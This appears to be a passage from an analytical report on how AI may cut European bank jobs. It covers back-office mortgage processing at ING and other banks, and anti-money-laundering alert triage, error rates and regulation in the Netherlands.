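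The Financial Times singled out France and Germany because their banks still have high cost-to-income ratios, but it gave no figures. The Next Web reasonably objects that works councils and collective bargaining make rapid cuts harder in both countries. Banks there may need savings most and be least able to make them quickly. Andrea Orcel, UniCredit's chief executive, has also said that dealing with AI's social impact could delay its adoption, and rightly so.

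Slow cuts may be enough, however, because the forecast runs over five years and much of the reduction could come through attrition. There are signs that banks in both countries are starting to cut costs. BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, has a savings programme that focuses on support staff, according to eFinancialCareers. This fits the forecast's focus on central services. In Germany, Commerzbank's chief executive expects AI to save about €350 million within a few years, Outlook Business reports, though that figure could include savings anywhere in the bank.

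### Bloomberg Intelligence's list from January 2025

Almost a year before Morgan Stanley's first forecast, Bloomberg Intelligence published one that named nearly the same functions. It surveyed 93 chief information and technology officers at banks around the world, who on average expected a net cut of 3% of their workforce. Nearly a quarter expected a cut of 5% to 10%. From these answers, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that banks worldwide would cut up to 200,000 jobs in three to five years, Fortune reports. Noetzel, who wrote the report, thought jobs in the back office, middle office and operations were most at risk. He also named know-your-customer (KYC) work and expected changes in customer service.

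Morgan Stanley expects a cut more than three times as deep as the other forecast does, although both come to about 200,000 jobs. Morgan Stanley's 212,000 jobs are 10% of the staff of 35 European lenders, while the other forecast's 200,000 are 3% of some 6.7 million bank employees worldwide.

The two firms' agreement on the functions is weaker evidence than it seems. Their methods differed, but both relied partly on what banks say about themselves. Morgan Stanley analysed individual lenders and cited the efficiency gains that many banks had quoted. The other firm surveyed technology chiefs, who have some reason to expect a lot from systems they chose. The 3% is an average of the survey answers, but Fortune credits the list of functions to Noetzel, and it may simply be his judgement.

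Morgan Stanley's analysts had probably also seen the earlier list, which the trade press was still repeating months later, for instance in a Retail Banker International report on job cuts at Dutch banks. There is no sign that they copied it, and many people in banking would have named the same departments anyway. The lists differ most clearly on customer service, which only Noetzel included, and the spread of chatbots so far fits the earlier list better.

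## The back office: payments, loan processing and documents

Much of the software that does a bank's routine back-office work follows fixed rules, some written decades ago, and does not use AI. To remove many more jobs, AI has to take over the work that those rules leave to people.

### Straight-through processing and its exceptions

For example, when one of the couple's monthly instalments is due, the lender's software requests the money from their current account at another bank. When the money arrives, the software matches it to the loan and updates the balance. Bankers call this **straight-through processing**, which means handling a request from start to finish with no manual step.

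Suppose the couple then change banks and pay one instalment themselves, but forget to give the loan number. The software can't match the payment to a loan, so it puts it in a queue. A clerk searches for borrowers with that surname and instalment amount, finds two, and writes to the sending bank to ask which one paid. By the time the bank answers, the loan system may have sent the couple a reminder about a missed payment, which the clerk then has to cancel.

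Bankers call payments that need manual handling "exceptions". These take most of the labour, since a payment that goes straight through takes no staff time. If 10,000 instalments arrive and 2% fail, the clerks spend their day on those 200, and speeding up the other 9,800 would save them no work.

AI can help match the 200 payments to borrowers. Older machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases, can suggest that a payment came from the borrower who always pays on that day of the month. Generative AI can interpret a message like "July, for the flat" and draft the letter to the sending bank. An AI agent could do both in turn and refer the payment to a clerk if two borrowers still fit.

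Toulon (2026), in *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient*, reports that BNY, an American bank that holds securities for investors, uses "digital employees" to check the name and destination on payment instructions before the money leaves. Staff who used to make some of these checks now train the software. The example comes from OpenAI, BNY's partner in the project, and Toulon gives no figures for errors or time saved.

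European banks' back offices will soon have half as long to correct mistakes in securities trades. On 11 October 2027, the EU, British and Swiss markets will start settling these trades one business day after the trade instead of two. Toulon thinks the change could increase hiring in operations at first, because many firms are badly prepared, and favour AI agents later.

### The couple's mortgage file, step by step

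Bank staff are much more likely to have to handle a new mortgage application than an instalment payment. About 80% of the mortgage applications ING receives fall outside its standard criteria, according to NL Times' *ING becomes first major Dutch bank to use AI* (2026), citing the newspaper Financieele Dagblad. The applicant may be self-employed, for example, or within ten years of retirement. Staff used to search the documents in these cases by hand.

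The table shows a plausible division of the work on the couple's loan. It is a composite, and not every bank uses every tool in it.

| Step | Fixed rules | Older machine learning | Generative AI or an AI agent | A person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the documents | Reject unreadable file types | Split the bundle and label each document | Label a document of an unfamiliar kind | Sort what the software could not |
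| Read the income | Compare the payslip with the bank statement | Find the salary on a familiar payslip | Read and summarise a small firm's accounts | Resolve contradictions |
| Get missing papers | Compare the file with a checklist | Little | Write to the couple and check what they send | Phone them if they are confused |
| Value the flat | Decide whether an automatic valuation is allowed | Estimate the price from similar sales | Summarise a valuer's report | Value unusual properties |
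| Prepare the decision | Apply the bank's lending limits | Score the risk of default | Explain the case and suggest a way forward | Decide |
| Draw up the contract and pay out | Fill in the standard contract and release the money | Flag an unusual payment | Draft a non-standard clause | Approve exceptions |
| Administer the loan | Collect and record instalments | Suggest a match for an unidentified payment | Read an email asking for a new payment date | Settle disputes |

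ING has described several of these steps, although its Dutch and German businesses use different tools. Sorting is the best documented. IT Finanzmagazin's *ING automatisiert Dokumenteneingang zu rund 80 Prozent mit Lösung von Insiders Technologies* (2026) reports that ING Germany receives six to seven million documents a year, many of them still on paper, and sorts them into about 400 classes. The German supplier Insiders Technologies says its software now does about 80% of the work of separating one document from the next and about 80% of the labelling.

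This looks more like older machine learning than generative AI, since ING's staff can train the software on new classes of document themselves, as they did with birth certificates for children's accounts. Given the two rates, between 60% and 80% of documents need no help at all, with the low end applying if the software fails at the two tasks on different documents and the high end if it fails at both on the same ones.

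The number of jobs involved may be modest. If a person needs one minute to sort a document, the software saves about 87,000 hours a year, the work of just over 50 full-time employees. Reading documents takes longer than sorting them, and in August 2026 ING Germany still described more automatic data extraction as its next step.

ING has gone further with document reading in the Netherlands. FF News' *Harvesting Trust* (2026), an interview with ING's chief operating officer, Marnix van Stiphout, mentions agents that retrieve salary details and agents that handle documents. ING plans to reuse the Dutch document reader in Germany and elsewhere, according to FStech's *All of ING's product fulfilment is likely to be impacted*.

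A bank can also avoid reading some documents. For certain German mortgages, ING uses software from fino digital to analyse the applicant's bank account and sort the transactions into 500 categories. ING then gives the customer a binding answer within 30 minutes. When the applicant's salary appears as a labelled transaction, the bank doesn't need a clerk or generative AI to copy it from a payslip.

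Missing documents cause much of the delay in mortgage decisions. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at the Canadian bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies the data. The 15 hours saved are probably mostly waiting time. If a file used to sit in a queue overnight until an employee noticed a missing page, an agent that detects it immediately saves the customer a day but the employee only a few minutes.

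ING's instructions for German mortgage brokers allow an automatic property check only for certain houses and for loans under €600,000. The software collects plot details from official land records, measures the building from aerial photographs, and works out the number of storeys from laser scans. The couple's €300,000 loan is well within the limit, but the rules exclude buildings divided into separately owned flats, so their application would presumably still go to a valuer.

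The file is then ready for a decision, which belongs to risk management. ING's newest agent helps with the preparation by analysing the application, explaining the possible outcomes and suggesting how to move the case forward. ING says an employee always makes the final decision. Van Stiphout told FF News that the bank gives an agent the same work instruction as a human colleague, with a limit at which it must ask for help.

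Generative AI is less useful once the bank has approved a loan, because fixed rules already handle ordinary instalments. When a borrower writes to ask for something less routine, such as skipping a month's payment, AI can identify the request and prepare the change. The bank can then use a fixed rule to check whether the contract allows it.

### How much of ING's progress comes from AI

ING's *Morgan Stanley European Financials Conference 2026* (2026), an investor presentation, shows that its average straight-through rate rose from 71% in 2023 to 78% in 2024 and 82% in 2025. The average covers 245 retail customer journeys, which are tasks such as opening an account. Quartr's summary of the event gives 350 journeys, possibly because it includes some outside retail banking.

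ING defines the rate as the percentage of a journey "that is handled without manual intervention". Read literally, this measures how much of each journey is automatic. It could also mean that 82% of requests need no employee, which is a much harder standard to meet. If a journey had ten steps and each had an independent 82% chance of needing no help, only about 14% of requests would get through all ten without an employee. ING also doesn't say in the slides whether common journeys count for more than rare ones, so the average could be high even if mortgages still need a lot of manual work.

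On either reading, the manual share fell from 29% to 18%, a drop of more than a third. The labour probably fell by less, because banks tend to automate the easiest exceptions first. Suppose 290 of every 1,000 requests once needed a clerk. If the bank automates 110 that took five minutes each, and the remaining 180 take 20 minutes each, the number of exceptions falls by 38% but the clerks' time falls by only 13%.

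AI accounts for some of the increase in straight-through rates, but it is impossible to tell how much. ING attributes the increase to a decade of digitalisation and lists AI separately. An online form that requires a date of birth before the customer can continue raises the rate without AI. But ING has also used machine learning for more than ten years, and some of it probably helps in these journeys.

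Gross mortgage production per FTE rose even faster, by 50% between 2023 and 2025. Gross production normally means the value of new loans before repayments. If ING uses the term this way, larger loans would raise the figure even if each employee handled no more of them. If loans were 15% larger, for example, a 50% rise in value would mean about 30% more mortgages per employee. A busier housing market could also have raised the figure, if the team had time to spare in 2023.

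AI agents can't explain this increase, because they came too late. ING's March 2026 slides describe its first agentic mortgage assistant as a live pilot, and Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* also dates the pilot to that month. Older AI may have contributed, but ING gives the figure on a slide that lists new technology as only one of several advantages of its service hubs abroad. The same slide reports 50% more wholesale lending deals per employee working on them. Wholesale lending is a very different business from mortgages, so the cause may be broader than mortgage software. The improvement was smaller across operations as a whole, where ING had 15% more "mobile primary customers" per operations FTE (roughly, customers who use ING as their main bank and also use its mobile services).

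Only the third figure, a 10% to 15% productivity gain in Dutch mortgages, is attributed directly to AI agents. It appears in Quartr's summary but not on the slides, so an ING manager probably gave it in the discussion. It is unclear from the summary whether the gain applies to all mortgage work or only to cases where staff used an agent. The pilot had barely begun, so the figure may also be based on only a few files.

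Even so, the figure is believable because it is modest. A gain of 10% to 15% means doing the same work in 9% to 13% fewer hours. Van Stiphout had earlier cited a 25% gain when AI is added to an operations process, in Computer Weekly's *ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI*. ING had also achieved a 50% gain over two years without agents, or about 22% a year, so the agents' gain equals about six to eight months of that earlier progress.

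Agents may improve quickly, and ING expects to offer fully instant mortgages in Germany by about March 2027. But if ING had published only the 50% figure, a reader in 2026 could easily have mistaken it for the effect of generative AI. Efficiency gains that other banks report without dates or definitions could be misread in the same way.

### ABN Amro, Lloyds and Commerzbank

ABN Amro uses AI for similar paperwork in company lending. Its *How AI helps us create long-term value* describes an assistant called Lenny, which fills in credit templates and drafts a credit proposal from documents a banker uploads. A person still has to choose the right documents and judge the proposal. The bank says this gives its corporate bankers more time for analysis, so although the task is clerical, at least some of the time saved goes to staff who deal with customers.

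The bank's description gives no figure for the time Lenny saves. Quartr's *ABN AMRO Bank (ABN) Morgan Stanley European Financials Conference 2026 summary* (2026) reports that AI in document processing and customer conversations has improved productivity, but also gives no figure. NL Times reports that in mortgages, ABN Amro and several other Dutch banks use AI mainly for limited tasks, such as processing documents and writing up meetings. This is little evidence to support the bank's plan to cut a fifth of its full-time staff, though the bank may have more that it hasn't published.

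Lloyds, a large British mortgage lender, has used an algorithm on its machine-learning platform to shorten the income check in a mortgage application from days to seconds, according to FF News. But full approval takes longer. In July 2026 Lloyds announced a plan to cut the wait to about three days using AI and blockchain, a kind of shared digital record, according to The Paypers' *Lloyds Bank to cut GBP 2 billion in costs under AI-led plan*. Other steps, such as getting a valuation or a missing document, can still delay an application after the income check is done.

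The three-day target is also hard to compare with ING's figures. ING now takes three days on average to process a Dutch application and aims for less than one. But its target excludes customers' response time and applies to 80% of cases. A bank could meet such a target while the slowest fifth of applications, which probably take the most labour, got no faster.

FStech's *Lloyds Banking Group targets £100m AI value in 2026 after £50m gain* (2026) reports that Lloyds introduced more than 50 generative AI tools in 2025, which produced about £50 million of value. The bank expected generative AI and agents to produce more than £100 million in 2026. The back office may account for little of this, because the reported examples are mostly in customer service and "value" can include extra income as well as lower costs. PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* puts the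 number of AI models at 800. The counts may not be comparable, but they suggest that most of the bank's AI is of the older, non-generative kind.

Commerzbank wants to use AI for whole processes rather than single tasks. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, the bank lists account switching, document checks, contract drafting and KYC as work for AI agents in the next phase. It already uses agents to help handle complaints from private customers. Computer Weekly reports that the bank plans to invest €600 million in AI over four years and expects about €500 million of additional value a year from 2030. Most of this is still a plan, and the figure covers far more than the back office.

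Banks give other reasons for these projects besides cutting staff. ING cites a coming shortage of qualified mortgage assessors. Its head of Dutch mortgages, Tom Degen, told Euromoney in *Europe's best for mortgage/home loans 2026* (2026) that ING can win customers with a faster answer, though it does not aim to be the cheapest lender. If that works, the back office will have more mortgages to process, which will use up some of the time AI saves.

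### Errors and the cost of checking

The time a tool saves also depends on how often it is wrong, and banks publish much less about this. ING told Dutch journalists that errors in tests of its mortgage system were "sporadic" and that it was still monitoring the system and fixing problems. That claim is hard to judge without an error rate or a description of the files ING tested. A system may do very well on applications from salaried couples but badly on those from the self-employed, which are the reason for using it.

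Small error rates add up in a long file. If AI copies 40 figures from the couple's documents and gets each one right 99% of the time, about a third of such files will contain at least one mistake. At 99.9%, about one file in 25 will. A wrong digit in an old phone number matters little, but reading a monthly salary of €4,800 as €8,400 could change the result.

When a page is missing, generative AI can also make up a plausible figure, whereas older software would usually stop and report the gap. FF News reports that ING continuously tests its systems for made-up figures. The Dutch central bank and financial markets regulator declined to comment on ING's project, but have warned in general that data errors in AI-assisted lending can harm consumers.

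Banks can reduce the risk by sending doubtful cases to a person. Document software typically gives each answer a confidence score, and an employee checks any answer that scores below a threshold set by the bank. Raising the threshold catches more mistakes but leaves more manual work. ING Germany could therefore raise its 80% sorting rate by accepting more errors, so an automation rate means little unless the error rate is also known.

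The time saved depends just as much on how staff check the results. If a clerk needs 30 minutes to enter a file and 10 to check what the AI entered, the bank saves 20 minutes. If she has to find every figure in the original documents again, it may save almost none. This may be one reason ING's reported gain is closer to 10% than 50%, even though the software can read a document in seconds.

### Old systems and scattered data

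Even an agent that reads payslips perfectly has to enter the salary in the bank's systems. At many banks, a core system holds the accounts, another system stores the documents and a third keeps the customer's address. They may record the same customer under different numbers, or under her maiden name in one and her married name in another. A clerk matches the records by opening all three and checking that the date of birth is the same. For an agent to do this, the bank has to give it safe access to all three systems and a reliable way to match the records. Some old systems offer no simple way for another program to change a record, and some update balances only overnight.

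ING calls itself a technology leader, but it too has had to deal with old systems. Before ING Germany bought its new sorting platform, it used a collection of heavily adapted systems that had built up over the years. In Spain, ING expects to have modernised 75% of its core system by the end of 2026, according to El Español's *ING habrá modernizado el 75% de su 'core' bancario* (2026). It finished moving its systems there to the group's private cloud in 2024, but moving an old program to new machines does not replace it. Once complete, the new design should make it easier to bring in technology from ING's other countries, such as a document reader built for the Netherlands.

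Some of the necessary data is outside the bank, so a bank can't solve this part of the problem by replacing its own computers. In a paper for German lawmakers, ING asks them to make it possible to collect and check property data with AI, and also mentions using land registers.

Van Stiphout, by contrast, told FF News that the main challenge is whether the organisation can adopt AI at scale, which includes retraining staff and adapting its risk controls. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since a bank with different systems in each country has to repeat much of this work in each one. But they affect the forecast differently, because training can take months while replacing a core system often takes years, and the forecast runs only to about 2030.

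AI may shorten that work too. Christiane Vorspel, Commerzbank's chief operating officer, has dealt with complex bank computer systems for more than 15 years, at Commerzbank and elsewhere. She said in an interview, *Christiane Vorspel conducts Commerzbank's agile AI orchestra* (Sleegers, 2026), that many attempts to simplify these systems fail because too few people are available to do the work. Her team is testing AI agents that translate an old program into a newer programming language and others that check the result for faults. Human developers remain in charge, and the code still has to pass the bank's usual tests.

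These were still trials in February 2026. If they succeed, some of AI's effect on back-office jobs will be indirect, because modern systems can use fixed rules to handle many requests that old systems leave to clerks.

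## Compliance: customer checks and money-laundering alerts

In 2025 Dutch banks employed about 13,000 people full time to prevent money laundering, roughly a fifth of the sector's staff, at a cost of €1.4 billion a year. DutchNews' *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025), which summarises a report in the newspaper Financieele Dagblad, takes these figures from the Dutch Banking Association, the banks' trade body. The banks expected about 2,600 of the jobs to go within two years as AI took over routine work. The Netherlands is therefore a good place to see whether AI reduces compliance staff, although Dutch banks had unusual reasons for hiring so many people.

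### From a new account to a report

Suppose a small company in Rotterdam imports used cars and wants a business account. Two people own it, one of them through a holding company abroad.

Dutch law requires a bank to identify its customers and find out where their money comes from and how they plan to use the account. At **onboarding**, when the bank takes on a customer such as an importer, an employee looks the company up in the trade register, traces its holding company to the person behind it, and checks the names against the sanctions lists. ABN Amro also uses software covering 100,000 public sources to search media archives and records of convictions. The bank then puts the customer in a risk category. If the search turns up an old fraud, the bank may refuse the importer, or accept it in a higher-risk category and watch it more closely.

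This information goes out of date, so the bank repeats the check in a **periodic review**, perhaps every year for a risky customer and every few years for the rest. A change of owner can also prompt a review. ABN Amro's *Gatekeeper of the financial system* lists both periodic and event-driven reviews as stages in the bank's relationship with a customer.

Between reviews, software monitors the account for signs of money laundering, usually after the payments have gone through. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper based on its members' experience, gives the example of a simple rule that raises an **alert** if a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. One weekend the importer sells five old cars for cash, and on Monday it deposits €12,000.

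An analyst now has to investigate. She looks at earlier deposits, considers whether the sum is normal for a business of this size, and may ask for the invoices. If they add up to €12,000 and the buyers seem real, she records the explanation and closes the alert. If she can't reasonably rule out money laundering, the bank must send a report to the financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects such reports. That office adds its own information and passes the cases it finds suspicious to law enforcement.

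The bank also has to decide whether to keep the customer and how closely to watch the account, possibly without ever learning whether its report was right.

### Why false alerts create so much work

Most alerts have an innocent explanation, even when the rules seem accurate. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and in one month 1,000 of them do something the bank ought to report. Its rules flag 80% of these customers and 2% of the others. That produces 800 alerts worth reporting and 19,980 that aren't, so analysts will find nothing wrong in about 96% of the 20,780 alerts. At half an hour per alert, reviewing them takes almost 10,400 hours, a month's work for about 75 full-time employees.

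If the bank raised the cash threshold from €10,000 to €20,000, the importer would no longer trigger an alert, but neither would a drug dealer who pays in €15,000 at a time. The association explains that such rules usually compare only one aspect of a customer's behaviour, such as the use of cash, with a fixed limit. They can't easily take into account that the importer has deposited similar sums every spring for six years.

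False alerts also inconvenience customers, who have to find old invoices and may be unable to use an account while the bank waits for an answer. ABN Amro's head of financial crime, Jaap van der Molen, told a conference in October 2025 that the checks cost companies and individuals an estimated €1 billion in paperwork, on top of the banks' €1.4 billion. He called this a "negative business case", because the authorities had seized only about €400 million in criminal assets in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the criminals whom the checks deter, but it explains why bankers want to reduce the work even if they think the checks are necessary.

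### What AI does at each step

At onboarding, generative AI can read the registration papers of the importer's holding company, even in a language nobody on the team knows, and set out the chain of owners. An employee still has to judge whether a car dealer has a sensible reason for owning its shares through three countries. In its March 2026 slides, ING says it aims to onboard all retail customers instantly and to cut the time it takes to onboard wholesale clients, which are mostly large companies, by 75%. The wholesale target concerns waiting time, so the saving in labour could be much smaller.

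Screening names and news also produces false matches. A search for a director with a common surname may return 30 articles about other people. Older software mostly compares spellings, so an analyst has to open the articles one by one. Generative AI can also compare details such as age, and rule out an article about a convicted 71-year-old man when the director is 34. It can make mistakes, for example if a newspaper printed the wrong age, so the analyst still has to check the likely matches and decide whether a real one is serious enough to matter.

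AI could remove many periodic reviews. The association wants banks to review customers mainly when something happens, instead of on a fixed schedule. A bank that reviews ordinary customers every five years reviews 20% of them each year. If only 5% have a relevant event in a year, three-quarters of those reviews disappear. But the bank needs reliable software to detect the events and a person to decide whether an event changes the customer's risk category.

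For monitoring, banks can train machine-learning models on past cases to find combinations of behaviour that earlier led to reports. Cash deposits just under the limit or transfers to a high-risk country may mean little alone, but a customer who makes both is more suspicious. Banks can also use models that need no past cases and pick out unusual behaviour. These may detect a new kind of crime, but much unusual behaviour is innocent. The association warns that such models generally produce more false alerts than models trained on past cases, so a bank that adds one may need more analysts. ING (2025) says it uses AI to detect unusual transaction patterns in several countries.

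The most direct way to save labour is a **triage model**, which ranks the alerts that the rules have already raised. The bank trains it on old alerts with known outcomes. The model then estimates the probability that each new alert will end in a report, and the bank automatically closes those below a threshold. The importer's alert might score low because the company has stable deposits and regularly pays tax from the same account.

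Suppose the bank in the example sets its threshold so that 95% of the alerts worth reporting stay open, and the model closes 60% of the false ones. The association mentions 95% as a target a bank might set, but the 60% is invented.

| In one month | Rules alone | Rules and a triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for analysts | 20,780 | 8,752 |
| False alerts among them | 19,980 | 7,992 |
| Alerts worth reporting among them | 800 | 760 |
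| Share worth reporting | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Reportable customers missed | 200 | 240 |

Analysts get 58% fewer alerts, and the bank misses 40 more cases. The bank probably saves less than 58% of analysts' hours, because the model tends to close alerts that analysts could have dismissed quickly. If those alerts would have taken 15 minutes each, half the average, the bank saves about 3,000 of its 10,400 hours, or 29%. More than nine in ten of the remaining alerts are still false.

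To save more, the bank has to speed up the investigations themselves. A model can help by showing an analyst why it gave a high score. In the association's example, cash paid in over the past three months accounts for 80% of the score and round amounts for another 15%, so the analyst knows where to start. According to ABN Amro's overview of its AI tools, its GAIVA tool summarises conversations with customers for AML analysts. A newer tool, Delphi, helps them with risk assessments. Van der Molen thought in 2025 that AI could "on paper" build an entire case file from transaction data and company records, with analysts needed only to verify the results.

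As with mortgage files, the time saved depends on how staff check the draft. If the draft mentions five invoices from the importer, the analyst can look at them in a few minutes. Checking whether the five buyers exist takes much longer, and she may be tempted to skip it if the draft is well written. At Dutch banks, analysts still decide whether to file a report, according to the association.

### How often the models are wrong

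Banks judge these models by **recall**, the share of cases worth investigating that the model flags, and **precision**, the share of its alerts that turn out to be worth investigating. Raising one usually lowers the other, so a bank can report far fewer false alerts simply by accepting more missed cases.

A recall of 95% can also overstate the share of reportable customers a bank catches. In the example, the rules flag 800 of the bank's 1,000 reportable customers and the triage model keeps 95% of those alerts, so the bank catches 760 customers, or 76%. The bank wouldn't know this figure, because no one has investigated the 200 customers the rules never flagged. The association acknowledges that true recall remains uncertain even for a bank with good records.

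The missed cases may also be similar. If 5% of reportable alerts concern one type of crime, such as VAT fraud through a chain of companies, a model could miss all of them and still catch 95% of the total. The association therefore recommends measuring performance for each type of risk as well as overall. Some banks train separate models for separate risks, which makes a weak model easier to find and replace, but these models are worse at detecting combinations of risks.

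Staff can look for missed cases by investigating a random sample of the alerts that the model closed, but this takes a lot of work. The model in the example closed 12,028 alerts, of which 40, or about one in 300, were worth reporting. If staff check 300 closed alerts, there is a 37% chance that they find none of the 40 and conclude that the model missed nothing. Analysts are scarce, so the samples tend to be small, and staff often review them more quickly than ordinary alerts.

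The best published Dutch material thus explains how to measure errors, but its 95% figure is only an example of a target, not a test result. Quartr reports that ING aims to use models of customer behaviour to automate 80% of "manual fallouts" in KYC, presumably the cases that software now passes to employees. That figure is even easier to misread. It is a goal for how much work to automate, and the error rate could be very low or rather high.

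Bunq, an online bank in Amsterdam, has relied heavily on AI for its monitoring. FF News describes the system as "completely automated", and bunq's head of data and AI, Ali el Hassouni, blames older rule-based systems for high rates of false alerts. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), once objected to bunq's approach. A court then ruled that DNB had been wrong to stop bunq from using AI for monitoring, according to *Rise of the machines*, a blog post by Moody's, which sells compliance software.

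The ruling settled whether bunq could use AI, but not how well its controls worked. DNB evidently still had concerns in August 2025, when it fined bunq €2.6 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. This evidence isn't enough to blame the AI, because a bank can have an excellent detection system and still fail to investigate what it detects. But the case is a reason for caution about the word "automated", since a system can raise and rank alerts without human help while many analysts still work through the results.

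### What the law leaves to people

From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation will replace most of the Dutch anti-money-laundering act and apply directly to banks throughout the EU. Article 76 of the regulation (European Union, 2024) expressly allows banks to use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions. One condition, according to the Dutch Banking Association, is that decisions to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship or change the level of checks must be subject to "meaningful human intervention". The association also includes decisions to block a transaction.

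It is unclear how this fits with instant onboarding for every retail customer. Supervisors may be satisfied if people set the rules, deal with doubtful applications and can overturn the result. If they expect an employee to consider each application before the bank accepts it, even two minutes per customer would add up to more than 33,000 hours for a million new customers, or the work of about 20 full-time employees. A large bank could afford that, but onboarding would no longer be instant. An employee with two minutes might also approve whatever the software recommends, which the word "meaningful" presumably rules out.

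The regulation seems to give less protection to the jobs of analysts who clear alerts. Closing a false alert leaves the customer's account unchanged, and the association does not list it among the decisions that need human intervention. It says banks can already close obvious false alerts automatically, provided that staff check random samples. So the regulation may preserve jobs in onboarding and in decisions about risky customers while leaving banks fairly free to cut the staff who review routine alerts. This is an inference from the association's account, and supervisors could take a stricter view.

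Reports to the authorities are harder to automate. The association says models might one day submit them automatically, but that strict quality checks would then be essential because of the effect on the people concerned. Dutch banks now report "unusual" activity, but from July 2027 they will report "suspicious" activity. The new word suggests a higher threshold. If supervisors interpret it that way, banks may file fewer reports but spend longer on each decision.

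Data-protection law adds further limits. A model that gives weight to foreign payments may flag more customers with relatives abroad, and banks must show that they treat such groups fairly. One test compares how often the model wrongly flags people in different groups. Customers' right to see how the model works is limited, however, because a detailed explanation could help criminals avoid detection. A Dutch court accepted this argument in another case involving bunq. The association notes that AML systems are currently outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which carries stricter rules.

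A bank is responsible for missed warning signs even if its software missed them. In July 2026, after examining five files, DNB fined ABN Amro €8.5 million for inadequate checks on high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024. NL Times' *ABN Amro fined €8.5 million for inadequate money laundering checks* (2026) reports that the warning signs included large cash withdrawals, frequent commission payments and possible attempts to get around the sanctions against Russia. The bank believed customers' explanations without verifying them and often closed investigations despite the higher risk. ABN Amro accepted the findings and the fine.

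DNB is unlikely to punish a bank for every case it misses. It imposed the fine for structural shortcomings, and reduced it from €10 million because the bank had begun to correct them. The Dutch Banking Association argues that a new model should not have to catch every case the old rules caught, as long as it performs better overall. But if DNB can find a structural problem in five files, good average performance is not a complete defence. Dutch prosecutors can also become involved, as they did in an earlier criminal investigation of ABN Amro, described in a statement of facts by the public prosecution service, the Openbaar Ministerie.

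AI might have helped with some of the failings that DNB found. ABN Amro had not consistently considered the warning signs together, which a model can do well. A model could also have drafted a list of the claims that needed proof. But a model trained on old decisions would have had a serious weakness, because if analysts had closed files too readily, it would have learned to treat similar cases as harmless and close them too. There is no indication that ABN Amro trained a model this way, but any bank whose past investigations were poor would have to correct its records before training a model on them, which means more work for experienced analysts.

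### How the Dutch departments grew, and how many jobs may go

Fines were the main reason the departments became so large. In September 2018 ING agreed to pay $900 million over failures in its money-laundering controls. DNB later ordered ABN Amro to review its customers and transactions for possible financial crime, as A-Team Insight reports in *ABN Amro could face AML charges*. NL Times' *ING to cut 1,250 jobs worldwide, 950 in the Netherlands* (2026) describes how the banks sharply expanded their AML units after such penalties.

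By October 2025, managers from ABN Amro, ING, Rabobank and ASN Bank were saying that the hiring drive was over. The expected loss of 2,600 jobs is a fifth of the AML workforce, which makes up about a fifth of all Dutch bank staff, so the loss comes to 4% of the sector's jobs. These AML cuts alone would take Dutch banks two-fifths of the way to the 10% cut that Morgan Stanley first forecast. But at a bank where AML staff make up only 5% of the workforce, cutting a fifth of them would remove just 1% of all jobs. The Dutch figures may therefore be a poor guide to the other banks in the forecast, particularly those that never had to hire on this scale.

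ABN Amro's plans seem to go further. In November 2025, when the bank announced a strategy that includes cutting a total of 5,200 FTEs by 2028, its chief executive, Marguerite Bérard, spoke of reducing AML positions by up to 35%. Most readers would understand Brussels Signal's *Dutch bank ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs by 2028* that way, although its wording could also apply the percentage to customer service and operations. The cut is deeper than the 20% that the sector expected, but 35% is a maximum, and the bank has given itself about a year longer.

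In March 2026, ING said it expected to have about 1,250 fewer operations FTEs by the end of the year, "among others" in KYC and related activities, which employed about 6,000 FTEs. If all the cuts fell there, ING would lose about a fifth of its KYC staff in a year. The true share is lower because some cuts will fall elsewhere, but it is unclear by how much. The 6,000 FTEs also work for ING around the world, so they should not be counted as nearly half of the 13,000 AML staff at Dutch banks.

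Public accounts differ on how many of the 1,250 jobs are in the Netherlands. *ING, Internal restructuring in Netherlands* (2026), a factsheet from Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large job cuts, places up to 950 of the 1,250 there, mainly in AML and related work. NL Times reports that ING had already notified the Dutch employment agency of the 950 in 2025, and that the two figures overlap only in part. The NL Times account seems more reliable because it explains where the 950 came from. Adding the two figures would count some jobs twice, and subtracting 950 from 1,250 would not give the number of cuts abroad.

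The same slides contain ING's best evidence that its KYC staff have become more productive. The number of files on private individuals handled per FTE rose by 21% between 2023 and 2025, so ING could handle a constant number of files with about 17% fewer people. The 21% figure excludes companies such as the car importer, whose files usually take much longer because someone has to establish who owns the company. It is also weak evidence of AI's effect, because ING lists it among the results of moving work to its service hubs abroad. The mix of files could also have changed. If more of them were simple renewals in 2025, each employee would have finished more without working faster.

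By late 2026 neither bank had shown how much of its planned reduction in AML work it had made. ING said on 29 October that it was "well on track" to deliver its outlook for the year, but this referred to the whole bank. On the same day it announced about 400 redundancies. These are in wholesale banking and result from a reorganisation that takes effect in March 2027, not from further KYC cuts, according to Morningstar's *ING Launches Buyback But Flags Job Cuts and Unit Restructuring* (2026).

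ABN Amro (2026) reported on 11 November that it had achieved about 46% of its staff reduction for 2028, though the pace had slowed. This figure also covers the whole bank. The bank added that Delphi had made risk assessments more efficient and improved their quality, while people continued to review the results. ABN Amro's AML analysts are therefore using AI while the bank cuts staff, but AI may explain little of the reduction. Dutch banks gave themselves two years, until October 2027, to make the 2,600 cuts.

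### Cleared backlogs and lighter rules

Some of these jobs would have disappeared without AI. After the fines, banks had to re-examine many existing customers as well as check new ones. Suppose a bank normally has 20,000 files a year and must also clear a backlog of 40,000 over four years. It needs enough staff for 30,000 files a year. Once the backlog is gone, it needs a third fewer staff, even if analysts work no faster. Managers at the October 2025 conference linked the end of the hiring drive to cleared backlogs. This could easily explain a 20% reduction, but confirming it would require knowing how large the backlogs actually were.

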